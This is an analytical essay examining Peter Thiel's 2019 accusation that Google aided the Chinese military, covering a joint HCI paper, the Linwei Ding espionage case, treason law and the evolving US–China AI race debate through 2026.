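Less than two weeks before Thiel's speech, the South China Morning Post reported on one joint paper. Chen wrote in *Google denies link to China’s military over touch-screen tools* that a Google scientist had helped researchers in Beijing develop software for selecting moving objects on a screen. Two unnamed Chinese researchers said it could help pilots pick out fast-moving targets, so China's J-20 stealth fighter might use it. The Week (2019) named the scientist as Shumin Zhai.

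The paper was probably either Huang, Tian and colleagues' *Understanding the Uncertainty in 1D Unidirectional Moving Target Selection* (2018) or a later one by the same group, since the 2018 results differ from those reported in the press. People who click on a moving object tend to land slightly behind it, and further behind when it moves faster. The researchers modelled the clicks' positions relative to the object's centre as a bell curve with mean a + bV + cW and variance d + eV² + fW² + gV/W, where V is the object's speed, W is its width, and a to g are constants estimated from experiments.

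When someone clicks near two moving objects, the software calculates how likely that click would be if the person had been aiming at each one, and selects the object with the higher likelihood. Twelve volunteers tried it with a mouse, playing a computer version of a phone game in which players hit falling black tiles. Their scores rose by 34 to 43 percent, and they made about a quarter fewer errors.

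The paper supports the first part of the charge only loosely. Most of its authors worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, with Chinese state funding. Zhai's address was Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, so closing the Beijing lab would not have prevented the collaboration.

The PLA could certainly obtain the work, because the researchers presented it, including the equations, at a conference in Montreal in April 2018. It is much harder to show that the army gained anything more. Nobody reported that the J-20 used the software, and Huang and colleagues had left touch screens and two-dimensional movement for future research. Zhai may have taught his co-authors things they didn't write down. In *Did Google Help China Develop Targeting Tech For 5th Gen Fighters?*, Zafar repeated another unnamed Chinese researcher's remark that foreign scientists could develop an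 algorithm without learning what it was for: "what we need is their brain." If he was right, a company could help the PLA without knowing it, but the remark is anonymous and doesn't show that this happened here.

Google said that nothing in the paper referred to a military application. Huang and colleagues introduce their work with the examples of video games, traffic control displays and video surveillance. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences had advertised the research as having prospects in "military, medical, education and digital entertainment", and reportedly deleted the military reference after the newspaper's story. Google's partner had therefore seen a military use, and perhaps Google should have asked about it. Failing to ask would be careless, but it would not be a decision to work with the PLA.

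Kania may have had this paper in mind when she mentioned "target recognition". If so, her concession is weaker than it sounds, because in this field a target is anything a user tries to click on. Software that recognises targets in images would be far more useful to an army, and a joint paper on that would be better evidence for Thiel's charge than anything he offered.

### What Google knew

Nobody has published a document or produced a named witness to show that Google's managers meant to help the PLA. Thiel came closest with his 2021 anecdote about questioning Google's AI staff on Xinjiang. According to Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel suggests Bitcoin may be ‘a Chinese financial weapon’* (2021), he accused them of "almost magical thinking" for treating the pretense that everything was fine as a way to engage with China. In reply, Google repeated that it did not work with the Chinese military.

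By Thiel's own account, Google's staff did not know whether China was using their technology, though a company with customers or partners in China should ask. Toner pointed out that much of the shared research was basic work in areas such as computer vision and speech recognition, which has both harmful and harmless uses. Any company that publishes such work knows that an army might use it. If publishing with that knowledge were treason, most of the field, including American universities, would be guilty too.

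Thiel seemed less focused on Google by then. In the same conversation, he said Apple, which makes most of its devices in China, was "probably the one" technology company that was "structurally a real problem" for American interests.

### Google's work for the Pentagon

The charge's claim that Google refused to work with the American military was wrong. Shanahan complained to the Senate in March 2019 about Google's "lack of willingness to support DOD programs", but acknowledged at the same hearing that the company had not refused. Google had let Maven lapse and declined to bid for JEDI, but Toner said that it was still working on projects for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Government Executive reported that Google was also still offering the military cloud storage and limited AI tools, and investing in start-ups that could do some of what it had done for Maven. Its former chief executive,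 Eric Schmidt, led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board while sitting on the board of Google's parent company.

Critics could fairly have said that Google was choosier than Amazon and Microsoft, which were competing hard for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. But Thiel's contrast between the American and Chinese militaries fits DeepMind, the focus of his speech, particularly badly, because DeepMind did no work for either military, according to Government Executive.

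### Infiltration and the Ding case

Thiel's question about foreign spies inside Google is a separate issue, because spies could have infiltrated the company without Google choosing to help anyone. He offered no evidence of infiltration in 2019, but a later case showed that the general worry was reasonable.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019, two months before Thiel's speech. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software used to train large AI models in Google's data centres. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and prosecutors added charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice said in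 *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

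On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company in Shanghai, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related firms. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

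Ding's case supports Thiel's remark that technology "gets stolen out the backdoor", but not his claim that Google chose to work with the Chinese military. Google had closed its Beijing lab more than two years before the thefts began. Prosecutors treated Google as the victim, and the company said it had cooperated with them. An employee's theft is also very weak evidence of what Google's managers had decided to do with the Chinese military.

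### The law of treason

Treason is the only crime the American Constitution defines. Article III limits it to levying war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A conviction requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act.

Even with proof that Google's research had improved a Chinese weapon, a prosecutor would have to show that China was an enemy, which in treason law generally means a country in open hostilities with the United States. In 2019 China was a rival and one of America's largest trading partners. The prosecutor would also have to prove that Google's managers intended to betray their country. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that aid to an enemy is not treason without that intent, and gave wartime profiteering as an example of such aid. Putting Chinese business ahead of American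 security would look much more like profiteering than treason.

Thiel may have meant "treasonous" loosely, but Trump repeated the accusation as a crime to investigate. Thiel's own comparison with the Manhattan Project shows how high the legal bar for treason is. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were executed in 1953 for their part in passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, yet they were charged with conspiracy to commit espionage, not treason.

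## The charge and the idea of a US–China AI race

By 2019, the idea that the US and China were in an AI race was about two years old, and many Americans accepted it. This made Thiel's charge easy to believe, even for people who knew nothing about Google's Beijing lab.

### How the race began

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's 2026 history of the idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race stem from this plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the plan with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as important as the space race.

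The Chinese plan was partly a response to the United States. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kania pointed to two events of 2016. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol at least ten years earlier than experts had expected, and the Chinese military took this as a sign of what American AI could do for command decisions. The Obama administration also published an AI research plan, which may have received more attention in Beijing than in Washington. Toner called it "a little bit farcical" that China wrote a strategy because America had one, and Americans then panicked that China had a strategy and they didn't.

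Kania thought the plan's talk of leading the world was normal for Chinese science policy. According to the plan itself, China was well behind in some respects. She saw the plan as part of a drive to keep a slowing economy growing, but she didn't think the worry was baseless. She called China "an AI powerhouse" and complained that the United States still seemed to take its lead for granted.

American technology companies soon used the idea of a race with China to seek government money and argue against restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. According to Transformer, one official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate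 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. By the summer of 2019 the idea had reached the Democratic presidential debates, where Pete Buttigieg said China could soon "run circles around us".

The companies used fear of China to argue that the government should fund them or leave them alone, while Thiel used it to argue that the FBI should question one of them, Google.

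### The atomic bomb

Thiel compared AI to nuclear weapons several times. In late 2019 he likened the argument over Project Maven to the 1940s debates about nuclear fission, and said that Silicon Valley had not yet had its own version of those debates (FedScoop). The comparison works best as a point about responsibility, since researchers whose work has military uses should probably consider those uses before an army does. Palmer Luckey, whose defence company Anduril had Thiel as an investor, wanted an American AI effort modelled on the nuclear arms race. He argued that the United States had been able to set the rules for nuclear weapons only because it was ahead.

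Thiel's charge is a poor guide to what an AI race would involve. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in the roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* that AI is not a weapon but a technology that improves other technologies. Kania made a similar point about the phrase "arms race". When people asked her who was winning, she asked whether they meant companies or countries, and whether winning meant building AGI or making the best use of AI across the economy.

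Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* what the two countries were racing toward, and expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to drones and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. Hwang used to lead Google's public policy on AI, so he had an interest in the dispute too, but Kania, a specialist in the Chinese military, reached a similar conclusion.

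Sam Biddle was harsher in The Intercept that July. He complained that nobody calling for victory could define it, and that speed was the real danger with a technology that demanded careful thought. China was using AI to watch and control its citizens, so in that contest, he wrote, "Second place sounds more than fine." This is a good reply to anyone who wants America to copy Chinese surveillance, but it does less to answer Thiel, who worried about what the Chinese army might do to other people.

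The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* gives a better reason to worry about China than the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb does. It argues that AI could help the Chinese Communist Party solve the old problem of governing 1.4 billion people from the centre, and let it offer the world a model that appears to work better than democracy. If so, being second in AI could matter a great deal even if AI never becomes a single decisive weapon.

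In response to Thiel's op-ed, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Business Insider (*Peter Thiel said that AI is a 'military technology'*, 2019) that technology is neutral and that people can use AI, like nuclear technology, for good or ill. Thiel could have agreed with most of that, since he had called AI dual-use himself. Fatma Kilinc-Karzan of Carnegie Mellon University made a stronger objection. Thiel had written that generals would be the first to use the new machine-learning tools, but she pointed out that ordinary Americans were already using AI every day.

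Thiel's own op-ed also weakened the comparison with the bomb. "Forget the sci-fi fantasy," he wrote, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Peter Thiel blames Silicon Valley elitism for Google’s AI work with China*, before naming computer vision and data analysis as the uses that mattered. Both are valuable to any army, but they seem closer to radar or better maps than to a nuclear weapon.

If AI did resemble the bomb, that would also be a reason to negotiate, as the nuclear powers eventually did. Pascal and Hwang wanted official talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command and control, an idea they took from an American government commission. But Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argued that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an agreement between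 the United States and China, although Transformer reported that they were considering official talks.

### Open research as a leak

Thiel objected that Google's "borderless" research benefited a rival that gave nothing in return. The exchange is unequal, since the Chinese army can read American research and need not publish what it builds with it. Kania also doubted that a Chinese company would ever flatly refuse its government. In *Google's AI Work in China Stirs Questions of Allegiance and National Security* (2019), Stratfor sided with Thiel. It argued that China was using theft to catch up with decades of American investment in a fraction of the time, and asked how the United States could protect what it had left.

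On Joe Rogan's podcast in 2024, Thiel gave a nuclear example that fits his op-ed's picture of a naive Google far better than the Manhattan Project does. In the transcript, published as *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he says he believes the United States gave India reactor technology on the assumption that India couldn't turn it into a weapon. India got the bomb in the mid-1970s. In his account, the technology ended up in a weapon without the help of a traitor or a spy.

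Civilian AI doesn't always transfer easily to military use. Toner gave the example of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site whose records are very good for predicting what people will buy there but don't help with analysing aerial images, which was Maven's job. Methods transfer more easily than data, however, and researchers publish their methods.

Kania thought openness was vital to innovation and worth defending. Open publishing also let each country see what the other was working on. She wanted guidelines on when to publish, and she worried at least as much about terrorists and criminals using published tools as about China. Toner wanted researchers to have better information about particular Chinese institutions, so that they knew what a collaboration might involve. Such information seems more useful than a general suspicion of research in China, because it would help scientists tell harmless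 partners from dangerous ones.

### What a company owes its country

Thiel went further at the Reagan forum than he had in the op-ed. He said that in a choice between the United States and China, "it is always the ethical decision to work with the U ...", and he found the debate odd. He argued that Silicon Valley had forgotten the large role military research played in creating it in the 1950s and 1960s. Josh Wolfe, a venture capitalist on the same panel, said some companies were simply avoiding trouble with their staff.

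The serious argument behind this is that voters elect the people who direct the American military but not Google's engineers. If Chinese companies have to help their army while American ones can refuse, the refusals could gradually weaken the American military's position against China's. The Federalist saw Thiel's call for a state-guided technology industry as part of a revival of Theodore Roosevelt's politics on the right, and thought it fair to ask why Google would work with China but turn down the Pentagon.

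The refusals had had little practical effect. Mike Brown, who ran the Pentagon's unit for working with technology companies, told the same panel that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project. He regretted what had happened with Maven but did not think it was typical. Google had never faced the choice Thiel described, because declining to renew one American contract did not commit the company to a Chinese one.

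Kania regarded the freedom to refuse military work as an American strength. Employees at Chinese companies who had moral qualms about such work could not organise a protest as Google's employees had. She also thought the Communist Party's growing control over technology companies might slow Chinese innovation in the long run.

Doherty objected to running a company for the national interest. He thought that talk of the nation covers for "those who are best able to manipulate the machinery of the state", and he named Palantir as a company that makes its money from the state. His suspicion is reasonable, because Palantir later won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while it pressed for more military AI spending to counter China, Transformer reports. Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, has argued that the Pentagon must adopt new technology faster and with less regulation because of the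 Chinese threat (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026)). Palantir would profit from this whether or not he is right.

Google has since moved a long way towards Thiel's position. In February 2025 it dropped the limits on weapons and surveillance that it had adopted after giving up Maven. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, helped write the announcement, which said that democracies should lead in AI. That December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for staff across the department.

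Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since replaced Google as the Pentagon's difficult supplier. The two have been in dispute since January 2026 over military uses of Anthropic's models and over mass domestic surveillance. The dispute reached a federal court in California in March. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's successor to the project Google left.

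Anthropic is hard to accuse of being soft on China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter export controls and warned that China could overtake the United States militarily if it builds powerful AI first. So a company can believe in the race and still want a say in how its own government uses its technology, a position that Thiel's "always" rules out.

### The turn to general intelligence

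The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, started work in March 2019, four months before Thiel's speech. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared enough to compete with China. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial AI companies and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Unlike Thiel's remedy, these restrictions targeted hardware, which is much easier to stop at a border than a published paper.

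ChatGPT came out a month later and changed what many people thought the race was about. Transformer describes officials who came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whichever country built it first would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article from Marine Corps University, considers AGI as a weapon that goes beyond nuclear precedents.

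These assumptions make the word "race" far more reasonable. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that American policy on cars has never been about winning a "car race" with China, and argues that race talk about AI comes from people with much stronger beliefs. They think AI might soon transform everything, or might destroy humanity unless careful developers get there first. Toner's objection, quoted in CSET's *The Case for Slowing Down AI*, is that AI has no finish line at which the first to arrive wins. That was a strong reply to an argument about computer vision, but it is weaker against one about AGI, because the two sides dispute whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead.

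It is also unclear whether China is running this race. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, while the five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The Chinese government has not centralised the country's computing power, as a serious state project would probably require. Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, but better evidence than the American speeches that assume a Chinese crash programme. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the two governments were "barely talking at all", which makes it harder for either to find out whether the other is racing.

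Thiel's 2019 case rested on none of this. In the op-ed, he doubted that DeepMind was clearly any closer to AGI. That was a fair view of a company then best known for game-playing AI, but it looks wrong now. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023, and the combined lab builds Gemini, a general-purpose model that can write, program and interpret images. In September 2026, Amodei was so worried by the pace of progress that he called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

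On this point Thiel's wild speech, with its alarm about DeepMind, has aged better than his careful op-ed.

He was slow to give up the op-ed's view. In later remarks published by COSM, a technology conference, he said that surveillance technology had transformed Chinese communism, and that this technology was "not AGI" and often "barely AI at all". He had a point about surveillance, but it was an awkward one for him to make because, as NBC San Diego noted, he had invested in the facial-recognition company Clearview AI.

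### Thiel on racing, 2024 and 2026

By August 2024 Thiel was arguing partly against the idea of a race, and he thought China was possibly "not even in the running". Joe Rogan gave him the usual argument that China would go "full-steam ahead" and so America had to do the same. Thiel replied that the Chinese Communist Party was fanatical about control and might therefore restrain AI. He said the party had already pushed aside the founders of its big internet companies because even a 20 percent risk of losing control may have been too much.

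He called all this very speculative and did not fully believe it. Later in the conversation he said there was still "a pretty crazy geopolitical race with China", citing military drones as an example. An enemy can jam the link to a human pilot, so each side has a reason to let AI fly the drone. He saw a logic to every step but no good endgame. The main alternative, global regulation of AI, sounded to him worse than the danger.

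Two years later Thiel made Rogan's argument himself. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, called on world leaders to regulate AI. On 30 June, on a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, Thiel said that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". The News International's *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (2026) says nobody was recording the panel. CNN's *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) took him to mean that the pope was serving China inadvertently.

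Thiel confirmed that reading in a September interview, which Constantin (2026) covered in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*. He said the Chinese Communist Party would ignore the pope but Americans might listen, so the encyclical would slow down only the American side. He added that he was not calling the pope an agent, only a "useful idiot". Seven years earlier, he had similarly begun by accusing Google of treason and then settled on calling it naive.

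The milder argument has some merit, since a country that restrains itself alone may lose ground to one that doesn't, and China has no obvious reason to obey a pope. But Leo had addressed world leaders in general, and Thiel himself had explained to Rogan why Beijing might want limits on AI for its own reasons. If Beijing does want limits, an agreement is at least possible, and calling for one does not help China. Thiel's deeper objection seems to be to global rules themselves, even ones that China signed. Tuddenham reports that in lectures in Nashville that autumn, Thiel presented AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government", which he associates with the Antichrist.

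Much of what Thiel said in 2019 resembles what American officials and executives say now, but there is little evidence that they got it from him. Altman had been talking about a Chinese Manhattan Project since 2017, and the commission that shaped later policy was already at work when Thiel spoke. Stratfor credited him with starting a debate about Google that summer, but Transformer's detailed history of the race idea does not mention the speech. The omission is not conclusive, because the history traces how companies used China to get what they wanted, whereas Thiel was attacking a company.

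Transformer mentions Thiel for his connections. David Sacks, who became Trump's chief adviser on AI, had worked with him at PayPal, and Thiel gave $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. If Thiel has influenced American policy on the race, he has probably done it more through people like these than through anything he said about Google.
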